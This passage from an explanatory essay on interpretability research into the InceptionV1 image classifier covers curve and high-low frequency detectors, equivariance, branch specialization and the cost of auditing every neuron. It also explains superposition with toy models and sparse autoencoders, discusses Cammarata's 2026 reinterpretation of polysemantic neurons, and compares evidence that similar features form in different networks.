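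The team expected to understand the curve family in a week, but the work took months and filled two articles. Cammarata and colleagues at first worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper, and ended by writing that a complete investigation "would take a book". They did not think every family needed this much study, since they had correctly understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. But a first glance had misled the researchers about the dog-fur neuron, 4a:143. Quick readings are useful, though nobody knows what share of them would hold up under months of testing.

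### Less obvious features and a longer circuit

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that the team had not predicted. This counters a suspicion that the curve detectors left open, that researchers only understand features they already expect. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. This often happens where an object in focus meets a blurred background, as with the feathers on a hummingbird's head. It can also happen within a single object, such as a music player with a brushed metal case and a shiny screen.

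The team used the weights to explain how these neurons work. All fifteen get their strongest inputs from the same two groups of neurons in the layer below, one that responds to fine detail and one that responds to smooth areas. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-detail group on one side and from the smooth group on the other, and this arrangement determines its orientation. The team confirmed the two groups by factorizing the weights and testing the resulting directions on artificial patterns. The account had exceptions. For example, the input neuron conv2d2:181 already compares textures on two sides, so it does not fit neatly in either group.

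High-low frequency detectors mainly help find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest weights from them, eight detect boundaries of some kind. Most of these eight ignore which side has the fine detail, since either arrangement can mark a boundary. Expanded weights clearly fail here. When the connection is traced from a fine-detail neuron in conv2d2 through the high-low frequency detectors to boundary detector 3b:345, the positive and negative paths cancel out. The fine-detail neuron therefore appears to have no influence, but it has a strong one, whose sign depends on where the detail appears.

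The dog-head circuit extends the approach to more complex features. For three of its four layers, the network keeps separate sets of neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other. It then combines them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The positions of the weights also make sense. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck receives positive weights from the head detector only on the side where the head should be. When the network combines the two directions, it shifts the weights so that the snout is in the same place in both cases.

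Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network could have used a much cruder method, such as looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They also noted that some connections bypass the left and right pathways, so the circuit explains only part of how the final neurons work. In the one test reported in the 2020 slides, the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads with necks, and the network misclassified animals that faced right. This confirms that the neuron matters and that its label is roughly correct, but does not test the mutual inhibition or the final merging step. "Zoom In" promised a full article on the circuit with more edits of this kind, but the *Distill* thread ended without one.

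### Patterns that could save work

Nobody could spend months on every ten neurons, so the team valued motifs. The most useful was equivariance, in which a network learns several transformed copies of the same feature. Rotating the input, for example, makes a different copy fire. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes copies that differ in rotation, size, color or left-right direction. The weights between families of copies follow the same symmetry, so one explanation could cover all the curve detectors.

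The team tested this by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was "abysmal", partly because nobody had tuned it. But in the layer that corresponds to mixed3b, it learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and fur detectors much like those in InceptionV1, which the researchers counted as a successful prediction. They also said they had chosen the curve detectors in their diagrams for their especially clean weights, so the rest of the family presumably follows the pattern less exactly.

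Equivariance saves less work deeper in the network. One explanation of the high-low frequency detectors covers fifteen neurons, and one of the curve detectors covers ten. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs take their place, perhaps because photographs rarely show animals such as dogs upside down, and an explanation of a mirrored pair covers only two neurons.

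*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) looked for larger-scale structure and found that related features tend to gather in the same branch of an Inception module. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 10^20. The 5×5 branch also has the largest window, which might explain why curves gather there, but the paper points out that the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has a window of the same size and specializes in color.

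When Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch still tended to be curve detectors. But even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight in that branch, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. A neuron's branch is therefore a useful hint about what it does, but researchers cannot study each branch in isolation.

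The last of these large patterns appears in the final convolutional layer of many image classifiers, where the weights form horizontal stripes. The team found the stripes by accident and at first thought they were a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) linked them to global average pooling, a final averaging step that discards the location of everything in the picture. They suggested that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position before pooling removes it. When they trained networks on pictures rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too. When they removed the pooling step, the stripes disappeared from InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not from VGG19.

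These experiments link a network's design to what it learns, but they do not explain what any neuron in the last layer detects. Petrov and colleagues named small scale as one of the major limitations of circuits research and hoped that larger structures would help. They also said they had no practical recommendation to make from the stripes. Branches, symmetries and stripes helped researchers decide where to look, but researchers still had to examine the neurons.

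### How much of the network the team covered

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the team's broadest published survey, covers the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers. It sorts the neurons into families using feature visualizations, photographs and the strongest weights. The survey grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network.

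The families become more varied from layer to layer. In conv2d0, about 85 percent of the neurons detect either edges or contrasting colors, according to the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*. Neurons in conv2d1 detect edges regardless of their exact position or which side is darker. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 detect lines, while others detect tiny curves and corners, and a single neuron detects very small circles. Neurons in mixed3a detect triangles, small circles and the absence of color, and those in mixed3b detect boundaries, spirals, parted fur and crude small heads.

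The circuits researchers suspected that some of the families were real divisions within the network, but they called others "categories of convenience" or said they had little confidence in them. A neuron could therefore be in the catalogue without anyone having reverse engineered it. The hardest cases were in mixed3b, where many neurons seemed to be a step towards detecting some part of an animal but also responded to many other things.

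In his slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 80 percent of early vision, which leaves roughly 210 of its 1,056 neurons without a good explanation. This suggests that about 2,150 of the 3,000 neurons the team understood were in later layers or inside the modules, where they made up about a quarter of the total. These figures are rough because they depend on the team's own judgment and on how one counts the units inside modules. In October 2021, Olah still put the share of the whole network that was understood at about 30 percent, and nobody seems to have continued the count since.

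Some of the neurons that the catalogue left unexplained could be explained only with a different method. The catalogue left conv2d1:44 unclassified, for instance, but Gorton's sparse autoencoder separated its activity into several features, including brightness gradients in different orientations and contrasts in color. The labels of other neurons were roughly right but incomplete. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" gives 3b:376 as an example of an object boundary detector. Gorton found that it contributed to two features, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur on one side. Gorton offered these as examples and did not measure how common such cases were, so they cannot be used to correct the 80 percent figure. They suggest that a well-understood neuron in the catalogue could still have an unnoticed second role.

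None of the nine articles in the *Distill* thread classified all the neurons of any layer beyond mixed3b, and Voss and colleagues wrote in "Branch Specialization" that they had no full taxonomy even of mixed4a, the next layer. The team had studied only selected neurons and circuits in later layers, such as the dog heads and a car detector. The handwritten circuit also stopped at mixed3b. The part of InceptionV1 that decides between categories, which an auditor would care about most, therefore remained mostly unexplained.

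Later work has only begun to fill this gap. More than ten years after InceptionV1 won the ImageNet contest, Bozoukov (2025) found examples of specialized branches in each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, but still called branch specialization in the later layers "an enigma" (*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*).

### What the rest would have cost

The layer sizes give an estimate of the remaining work. The table lists the number of output channels in each layer and the number of neuron pairs between adjacent layers, since each pair has a set of weights that someone would need to explain.

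| | First five layers | Later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,056 | 4,752 | 5,808 |
| Pairs in adjacent layers | 188,416 | 3,023,872 | 3,212,288 |

The catalogue covered 18 percent of these neurons, but connections among the catalogued neurons make up only 6 percent of the total. Later layers are wider, and the number of connections between two neighboring layers grows with the product of their widths. The team had therefore surveyed a part of the network with far fewer connections per neuron than the rest.

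The published figures also allow a rough estimate of time. The team reported thousands of hours of work on individual neurons and understood about 3,000 of them quite well, which suggests an hour or somewhat more for each. At one hour each, all 5,808 neurons would take one person about three years of full-time work. Studying every neuron as closely as the curve detectors would take about 145 years, if the team's months of work on those detectors amounted to 500 hours, or 50 hours per neuron. Examining the connections, at one minute for each of the 3.2 million pairs, would add about 27 years.

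| Task | InceptionV1 | Network ten times as wide and ten times as deep |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per neuron | 3 years | 290 years |
| Fifty hours per neuron | 145 years | 14,500 years |
| One minute per pair of neurons | 27 years | 27,000 years |
| One minute for each neuron's 50 strongest inputs | 2.4 years | 240 years |

These estimates are in person-years of 2,000 hours. The true numbers could easily be several times higher or lower, but how they grow with network size is more certain. A network ten times as deep has about ten times as many neurons and pairs, while one ten times as wide has ten times as many neurons and a hundred times as many pairs.

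For InceptionV1, these estimates support the team's optimism. *Distill* had described the network as small enough for "a group effort", and ten people could have spent an hour on every neuron within a few months. The thousand auditors that Olah imagined in 2021 could look at every neuron in the much larger network in the table in about four months, but looking at every pair would take them 27 years.

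One could avoid this by examining only the strongest connections, as the early vision catalogue did. For each neuron, it showed the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layer below. With this approach, the work grows only as fast as the number of neurons. But for a neuron in mixed3b those 50 are about a fifth of its inputs, and in a network ten times as wide they would be about 2 percent. More and more of the small weights that the team already worried about would go unexamined, and polysemantic neurons make the problem worse.

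Symmetry reduces the work mainly in the early layers, which needed the least work to begin with. Another obstacle is that researchers have to work through the layers in order, because a label for a late neuron is only as reliable as the labels of the neurons that feed it. At a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a listener questioned how anyone could trust such labels. Olah replied that researchers could trace a circuit all the way back to the input, but that this was "a lot of work".

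By 2020 software could produce the visualizations, example photographs and weights for each neuron, but a person still had to decide what the neuron detected. The best-known attempt to automate that step, Network Dissection, matched each neuron's activity against labels that people had drawn on images. According to the early vision catalogue, Network Dissection often linked curve or boundary detectors in mixed3b weakly to whole objects that such an early layer was unlikely to recognize. Its best match for neuron 372 was a cat, although the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. An automatic method limited to a fixed list of human labels was bound to miss features nobody had thought to list, such as high-low frequency detectors. Without better automation, the method that had worked on ten curve detectors could not realistically be applied to a network thousands of times larger.

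## Was superposition the right explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things?

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. Polysemantic neurons like this one also make the neurons connected to them harder to interpret, and the problem grows with the length of the circuit. If each neuron has five meanings, a connection between two neurons can be read in 25 ways, and a path through four can be read in 625. The weights alone do not show which of these readings matter.

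Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that neuron 4e:55 detects something cats and cars have in common. Feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they took these to be separate triggers, "not some subtle shared feature". They also distinguished the neuron from those that respond to several cases of one thing, such as the neuron for dog heads facing either way. Their explanation of why training would produce a neuron with unrelated triggers came from a single circuit.

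### The car circuit

The circuit begins with a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars from their wheels and windows. In the next layer, mixed4d, the car signal spreads over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, although the researchers might have expected another neuron dedicated to cars.

The network had a clean car neuron in an earlier layer, then mixed its signal with something else in a later one. Olah and colleagues concluded from this order that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate" and that superposition explained it. If cars and dogs had been mixed from the start, the network might never have learned to separate them. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, a later layer can still distinguish them, and the network does not need to dedicate a whole neuron to cars.

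This conclusion also requires that the neurons in mixed4d really are dog detectors and that something later in the network recovers the car from the pattern across them. *Zoom In* inferred that the neurons were dog detectors mostly from what they looked like, and it described no later neuron that recovers the car.

### How overlapping directions can hold extra features

The idea itself is sound mathematics. Suppose a layer has two units and has to record three features. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

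d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer records the features by adding up their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature: h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. A later neuron reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of h with dᵢ and applying a ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so the first readout is

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

and the other two have the same form.

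| Features present | Recorded as h | Readouts (y₁, y₂, y₃) |
|---|---|---|
| First at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.5 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the scheme works perfectly, because the interference with the other two readouts is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are present at full strength, each is read out at half strength. If one is weaker, it can vanish, and three equal features cancel out.

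Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is 57 percent, and superposition would garble most of the inputs that contain a feature.

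Wider layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions at nearly right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of units, while the number at exact right angles only equals it. In a layer as wide as mixed4d, with 528 channels, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.04. Ten other features active at full strength would add noise of about 0.14 to a readout, and a small negative constant before the ReLU can mostly remove noise of that size. A hundred active features would add about 0.44.

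InceptionV1 cannot use all this room because every neuron ends in a ReLU, so no activation is negative. Two lists of non-negative numbers are nearly at right angles only if their large values are in different places, so features stay distinct only if they use mostly different neurons. Even so, if each feature used five of a layer's 528 neurons and shared at most one with any other feature, the layer could hold up to about 13,900 features. Each neuron would then be part of about 130 features, and looking at neurons one at a time would be nearly useless.

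### What the toy models established

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues, Olah among them, tested whether ordinary training finds arrangements like these. They trained very small networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each input was a list of numbers, most of them zero, and the network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then restore it:

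h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, and column *i* of the matrix W is the direction that represents it in the network. The loss has no term that directly rewards packing features together.

A network with two hidden units, trained on five features, represented more of them as they became rarer. When the features were always present, it represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU at the output, the network never represented more features than it had hidden units.

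These experiments show that gradient descent can produce superposition and that rare features encourage it, but they leave open whether superposition explains neuron 4e:55. The main experiments used independent features, a network trained only to reproduce its input, and hidden units with no ReLU. Without a ReLU, nothing in particular encourages each unit to represent a single feature. The researchers expected two opposing forces in real networks. Applying a ReLU to each neuron separately creates what they called a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons, while superposition works against that alignment. In a further experiment, they added a ReLU to the hidden units and trained the network to compute absolute values. The units still came to represent several features as the features became rarer.

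Features in photographs often occur together, as wheels do with windows and snouts with fur. "Toy Models of Superposition" found that when some artificial features tended to occur together, a network sometimes merged them into one direction if it had too little room to keep them apart. A neuron formed this way would respond to several related things, unlike a neuron that responds to both cars and dogs.

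A neuron can also respond to several things without any superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, there are two features, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, one computing x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂ (leaving out the ReLU). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But there are no more features than neurons, and a later layer can recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting, because the features are only represented along different axes from the neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a network has more features than neurons. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the features or examining how later layers use them.

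### Taking the mixture apart with sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold more features than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that revealed the missing curve detectors, does this by rewriting a layer's activations, x, as a sum of directions from its learned list:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

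Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature and each dᵢ its direction. The list is usually several times longer than the layer is wide, so without some restriction there would be endless ways to rewrite the same activations. Training therefore minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the total strength of the active features, which keeps most features at zero for any given input. The constant λ sets how heavily the L1 penalty is weighted.

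In the example with three directions at 120 degrees, the direct readouts gave only half of each feature when the first two were both present at strength 1. A sparse solution recovers both in full, because d₁ + d₂ reproduces h exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. But if the list has room for a fourth direction that points along h, that direction alone also reproduces h exactly, at a penalty of only λ. If the two features often occur together, training may well learn their combination as a separate feature. The loss favors descriptions of the activations that have a low penalty, and these need not divide the activations the way later layers do.

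Gorton applied the method to the first five layers of InceptionV1, which Olah's team had catalogued. The neurons there were already well described, so they were an unusually good check on what an autoencoder adds. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many possible features as there were neurons in the layer or branch it covered. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each image, favoring positions with strong activity because most of an image is background. The training used five billion samples in total. To save compute, Gorton covered only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b. In mixed3b this was the 5×5 branch with the curve detectors, where the autoencoder had 768 possible features for 96 neurons.

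The autoencoder found the missing curve detectors and also many curve features that closely matched known neurons, so for those orientations it largely confirmed the neuron-by-neuron work. Gorton tested both kinds of feature on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the *Distill* team had done. This makes the evidence for the missing detectors more convincing than suggestive photographs alone would be.

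The double-curve neuron 3b:359 is the most useful case for judging superposition. The autoencoder split most of its activity into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties (λ). As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened.

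That pattern supports the idea that the neuron combines two simpler features. It does not prove it, because the result changed with λ, which the researcher chooses, and nothing in the network determines the right value. A more direct test, which Gorton did not do, would examine the weights from 3b:359 to neurons in mixed4a. If some of those neurons use only one of the two orientations, with help from other neurons to cancel the second, then the network uses them as separate features.

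The results also concern the easiest part of the network. All of the examples combine similar things, such as curves with curves or boundaries with furry boundaries, and none combines unrelated ones, such as cars and dogs. Gorton ran preliminary autoencoders on later layers, but used them to find out which branches the features came from. In mixed5b, the last convolutional layer, most features drew on neurons in several branches.

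### Cammarata's rereading of the two examples

Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the car circuit in 2019, was at the interpretability company Goodfire by 2026. In October of that year, his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* withdrew the conclusion he and Olah had drawn. The circuit had spread a car signal over supposed dog neurons, and they had assumed that later neurons recover it. "But nothing reads that combination," Cammarata now wrote. He had never seen another circuit of this kind and knew of no other published example.

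This objection matters because a network can use a stored feature only if something can retrieve it. To retrieve the car, a later neuron would need positive weights from the neurons that carry it and some way to cancel their response to dogs. Without such a mechanism, the circuit shows only that one neuron feeds several others, which is true of almost every neuron in the network. The mechanism could be spread thinly over many neurons and so be easy to miss, but the burden of proof is on those who claim there is a code.

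InceptionV1 can identify several kinds of car, so the car signal must still reach the output. 高 (2026) describes an explanation from Cammarata's team in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The team traced gradients through the circuit and selectively cut its connections, using AI agents for much of the work. It concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, so a car seen head-on activates them for the same reason a dog does. Their output then feeds separate circuits for cars and for dogs.

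The two readings imply different responses to a car seen from the side. If these neurons store the presence of a car, the angle should matter little. If they detect things that face the camera, a side view should excite them much less than a front view, even when the mixed4c car neuron responds equally to both. Showing the network photographs of the same cars from several angles would be a simple and fairly decisive test.

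Cammarata blames the original mistake largely on feature visualization. InceptionV1 has many features for dogs because so many ImageNet categories are dog breeds. The optimization can easily drift toward fur and snouts and, according to 高, get stuck there. The resulting picture does excite the neuron, but it exaggerates the most common cause of its activation. This weakens the claim in *Zoom In* that such pictures show what a neuron is for. The account of the curve detectors is safer, because the team also tested those neurons with drawn curves and rebuilt them by hand.

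DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports a similar reinterpretation of the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, which Cammarata now thinks detects a sharp V that opens outward. The outline of a cat's face has this shape, as do fox faces, some car fronts, flames and jets of water. Soft, round shapes suppress the neuron. To get clearer pictures, the team kept its search close to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and examined images that lower the activation as well as those that raise it.

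The flames and water jets are the best evidence that the neuron detects V shapes, because a V detector should respond to them, while a neuron that had combined cats with cars would not be expected to. A description that covers only cats, cars and foxes would explain nothing new, since all three had appeared in the 2017 visualizations. The legs in the original description are harder to fit with a V detector, and DeepTech深科技 and 高 give no examples that include legs.

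The round shapes are weaker evidence. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), which studied the images that most inhibit InceptionV1's units, pointed out that the ReLU makes the two extremes of a neuron's range unequal. Once a neuron is below zero, it passes zero to later layers however strongly a picture inhibits it. Round shapes can still affect the output when they appear next to a V, but a ball on its own produces the same zero output as a blank wall that leaves the neuron below zero.

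The new method could mislead too, because a search that prevents whiskers and fur from building up will produce cleaner geometry whether or not the neuron responds to them. Testing the neuron on drawings would help settle this, as it did for curves. If plain black V shapes excite 4e:55 about as much as cats do, Olah and colleagues were wrong to rule out a shared feature. If the neuron responds to the V only when the surface is furry or metallic, it depends on more than shape, and the old description is still partly right.

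### Networks with cleaner last layers

Reinterpreting two neurons would not explain the rest of the late layers, which had looked much worse. 高 says the old estimate was that people could make sense of about 5 percent of the neurons in the last layer, and Cammarata recalls "almost none". Superposition could explain this, since late layers must handle a vast number of rare and specific things. Cammarata instead blames the network's design, which he thinks made the later layers "overflow", and says that weak tools made the problem look worse.

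InceptionV1, from 2014, predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. It also lacks residual connections, which let information skip layers, so anything a late layer needs must pass through the neurons of every earlier layer. This plausibly forces neurons to carry information for later layers as well as detect things.

Cammarata trained a network of the same size as InceptionV1 on the same data, with what he calls ordinary improvements. He found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer "easily interpretable", and he describes it as the first nontrivial network he feels he mostly understands. If InceptionV1 mixed unrelated concepts because it had too few neurons, this network should have had to mix them too. This is the strongest part of the case because it compares whole layers rather than reinterpreting one neuron.

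It is less clear how much credit the design deserves. DeepTech深科技 identifies the cleaner network as a ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 with residual connections and several other changes. Comparing it with InceptionV1 shows that some combination of those changes helps, but not which. The tools also improved between the two counts, and 高 reports that they make the original InceptionV1 considerably more readable too, so they account for part of the rise from about 5 percent to 99 percent. The network must also account for part of it, since Cammarata says the original design still produces messy late layers when he retrains it and examines it with current methods.

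"Easily interpretable" is also a judgment, and a loose standard could inflate the percentage. The curve detectors had to meet a much stricter standard. But if people applied the same loose standard to the retrained InceptionV1 and still found its late layers messy, there would still be a difference between the networks, even if the exact percentage was inflated.

### Shortage of space and broader neurons

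The toy models predict that if a network shrinks while the number of features stays the same, it will pack more of them together, provided they are rare. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range in size and found all of them broadly readable. A single neuron in the smaller versions might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. On this account, shrinking the network made its concepts coarser but did not make a neuron combine unrelated ones.

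According to DeepTech深科技 and 高, he constrained the original design much more tightly by cutting one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to ten and retraining the network. 高 identifies the layer as mixed3b and says the training started from scratch. Because the network had no residual connections, all the information about the image that reached later layers had to pass through those ten neurons. One came to detect curves and closed loops, replacing the ten separate curve detectors. Two others detected various round shapes.

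This result is striking, but mixed3b is an odd place to look for superposition. The toy models predict packing when features are rare, and curves are common enough that a single curve neuron, 3b:379, fired in 11 percent of cases. Curves of different orientations are also closely related, and the toy models merged related features when space ran out, so the merger fits both accounts. Narrowing mixed5a or mixed5b in a similar way would distinguish the accounts better, because a network has to recognize things there that appear in one picture in a thousand. The 300-fold range includes such layers and is therefore better evidence, although even the smallest of those networks may have had more than ten neurons per layer.

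Cammarata calls the process that broadens a neuron recursive generalization. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, extends to something similar, and then extends again from there. 高 gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It might extend by color to other yellow things, by shape to round ones, and by setting to a dog in a field of flowers, and end up responding to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the rapeseed flower, the dog and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata also tracked the least readable neurons he could find while retraining the original InceptionV1, and saw them extend to things he considered related.

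With enough steps, though, a person can connect almost anything to anything. To test recursive generalization, researchers could mix the triggers of different neurons at random and ask judges to find a chain through each list, without telling them which lists are real. If the judges do nearly as well on the random lists, a plausible chain is no evidence of how the neuron developed. Researchers could also check the order in which responses appear during training. Under recursive generalization, a neuron that first responds to flowers should respond to dogs only after it responds to something that links the two. If the responses to dogs and flowers developed independently, superposition would be the better explanation.

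Even if the idea is right, it solves only part of the problem that polysemantic neurons create. Once a researcher knows that 4e:55 detects a V, there is one possible relation between it and another such neuron instead of 25. But a neuron that responds to flowers, balls, dogs and broccoli is still hard to audit, however it came to respond to them, because a weight from it to a later neuron might be there for any of the four. Cammarata's answer is to study why things share a neuron and how the circuits around it use them. This makes the neuron understandable in principle but leaves much of the work to be done.

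### Whether superposition survives elsewhere in the network

Cammarata is equally skeptical of sparse autoencoders. He reports that in his tests their features responded to a range of things several times broader than the neurons did, and suggests that some celebrated features may be artifacts of the tool. Gorton's results suggest the opposite, at least for early vision, where the autoencoder split a broad neuron into narrower parts. The breadth of the features depends on the length of the list and the penalty λ, so both findings could hold for the settings and layers that produced them. As the example with the fourth direction showed, autoencoders cannot by themselves establish that the network uses the features they find.

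The missing curve detectors still count against a simple picture in which every feature has its own neuron. They fit Cammarata's view that related things share neurons, but fit less well with his advice to read the neurons directly, because people who had done that for months had missed them. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he has acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

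Residual connections may also reduce mixing in the neurons by moving it into the channel that runs past them. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) makes a similar argument about transformers, the networks behind most language models. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where every layer's output accumulates and the need for compression is greatest. She thinks packing features into the neurons, which have to compute with what they receive, would create too much interference to be worth it.

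If the same division holds in a ConvNeXt, the network could have both 99 percent readable neurons and heavy superposition. Cammarata's comparison would still show that superposition was the wrong explanation for most of the unreadable *neurons* in InceptionV1, which has no residual stream that could hold superposed features. DeepTech深科技 cautions that the superposition hypothesis has theoretical and experimental support and that the essay has not overturned it. For vision networks, that support is now mainly the toy models, which show what training can do with rare and independent features, and a set of early-layer combinations whose members are all related. Unless someone finds a neuron that reads the car feature, the example that first persuaded the circuits researchers no longer supports the hypothesis.

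## Do the same features and circuits form in different networks?

How far the circuits researchers' findings about InceptionV1 apply to other networks depends on universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues drew a comparison with biology. If every species had cells with completely different parts, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and would concentrate on a few species that people cared about. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it for every new model, but if it failed, they would have to study each important model separately.

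Olah put the claim most strongly in 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that it was already impressive for the same features to form in different networks, but that the most remarkable part was that the same circuits formed too. He said a network was "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together".

### Three ways for networks to be alike

Researchers have tested at least three different claims under the name of universality, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

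| What two networks might share | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | They treat the same inputs as similar to each other | Compare the distances between inputs in the two networks |
| Features | They contain neurons or directions that respond to the same property | Match neurons or directions, then check what each responds to |
| Circuits | They build a feature from the same parts in the same arrangement | Compare the weights |

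Two networks can share representations but not neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activations (1, 0) for a picture of a cat and (0, 1) for a picture of a car. In another network, the same pictures produce (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The pictures are about 1.4 apart in both layers, so the layers are identical under a measure based on distance. But only the first network has a neuron for cats. In the second, both neurons respond to both pictures, and the cat feature exists only as a direction.

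Different networks can also form the same feature through different circuits. Another network could recognize dog heads without InceptionV1's separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and someone who compared only the final neurons would not notice the difference.

### The evidence of 2020 and 2021

When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, they had seen only a couple of simple features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, recur across networks. They had found them in AlexNet (the 2012 ImageNet winner), InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labeled by scene instead of by object. They called this evidence anecdotal. They had not compared networks systematically and could not tell whether these features were typical.

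Ten months later, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* provided better evidence for one of the two families. AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 all had these detectors between 29 and 33 percent of the way through their layers, and in each network the detectors together covered every orientation. The team also split the detectors' incoming weights into two components in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3. As in InceptionV1, one component was for fine detail and the other for smooth areas, and their weights were nearly opposite at each position.

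This supports shared circuits as well as shared features. The team had worried that InceptionV1's narrow middle layers might produce such a tidy two-part pattern by themselves, but the pattern also appeared in networks without them. Because the team had asked the program for two components, the result shows only that the two were recognizably the same in each network. The weights also had the same arrangement, which is a weaker finding than Olah's phrase about learning the same weights suggests. The evidence was thinner for different training data, since the team reported only three candidate detectors in the AlexNet trained on scenes.

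All these networks were convolutional, and the team had looked for features it already knew from InceptionV1. This approach can show that a feature recurs in another network, but not what share of a network's features recur.

### Why matching activations is not enough

Others had already found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not consider this decisive evidence that the networks had learned the same features. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often fire on the same photographs, even though the two features differ in important ways.

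An invented example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that, in 10,000 patches of photographs, a fur neuron fires on 500 and a dog-body neuron on 400, and that both fire on 380 of the same patches. If each neuron is either on or off, the correlation between them is 0.84, which most studies would count as an excellent match.

The same mistake can happen within a single network. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example of a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but has not yet combined them into a dog-head detector. A researcher who looks for a combination of neurons in that layer that predicts dog heads will still find one. To tell correlated features apart, researchers need to examine the weights or use pictures that show some of the features without the others, such as a bear or a fur coat.

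*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was the forerunner of these comparisons. The researchers trained four AlexNet-based networks on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The networks' accuracy ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. For each neuron in one network, the researchers then found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own across the ImageNet validation images.

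In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The averages were highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lower in between. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared a core of features, while some rarer features formed in one network but not another. A second similarity measure, which can also detect nonlinear relations, gave much the same results.

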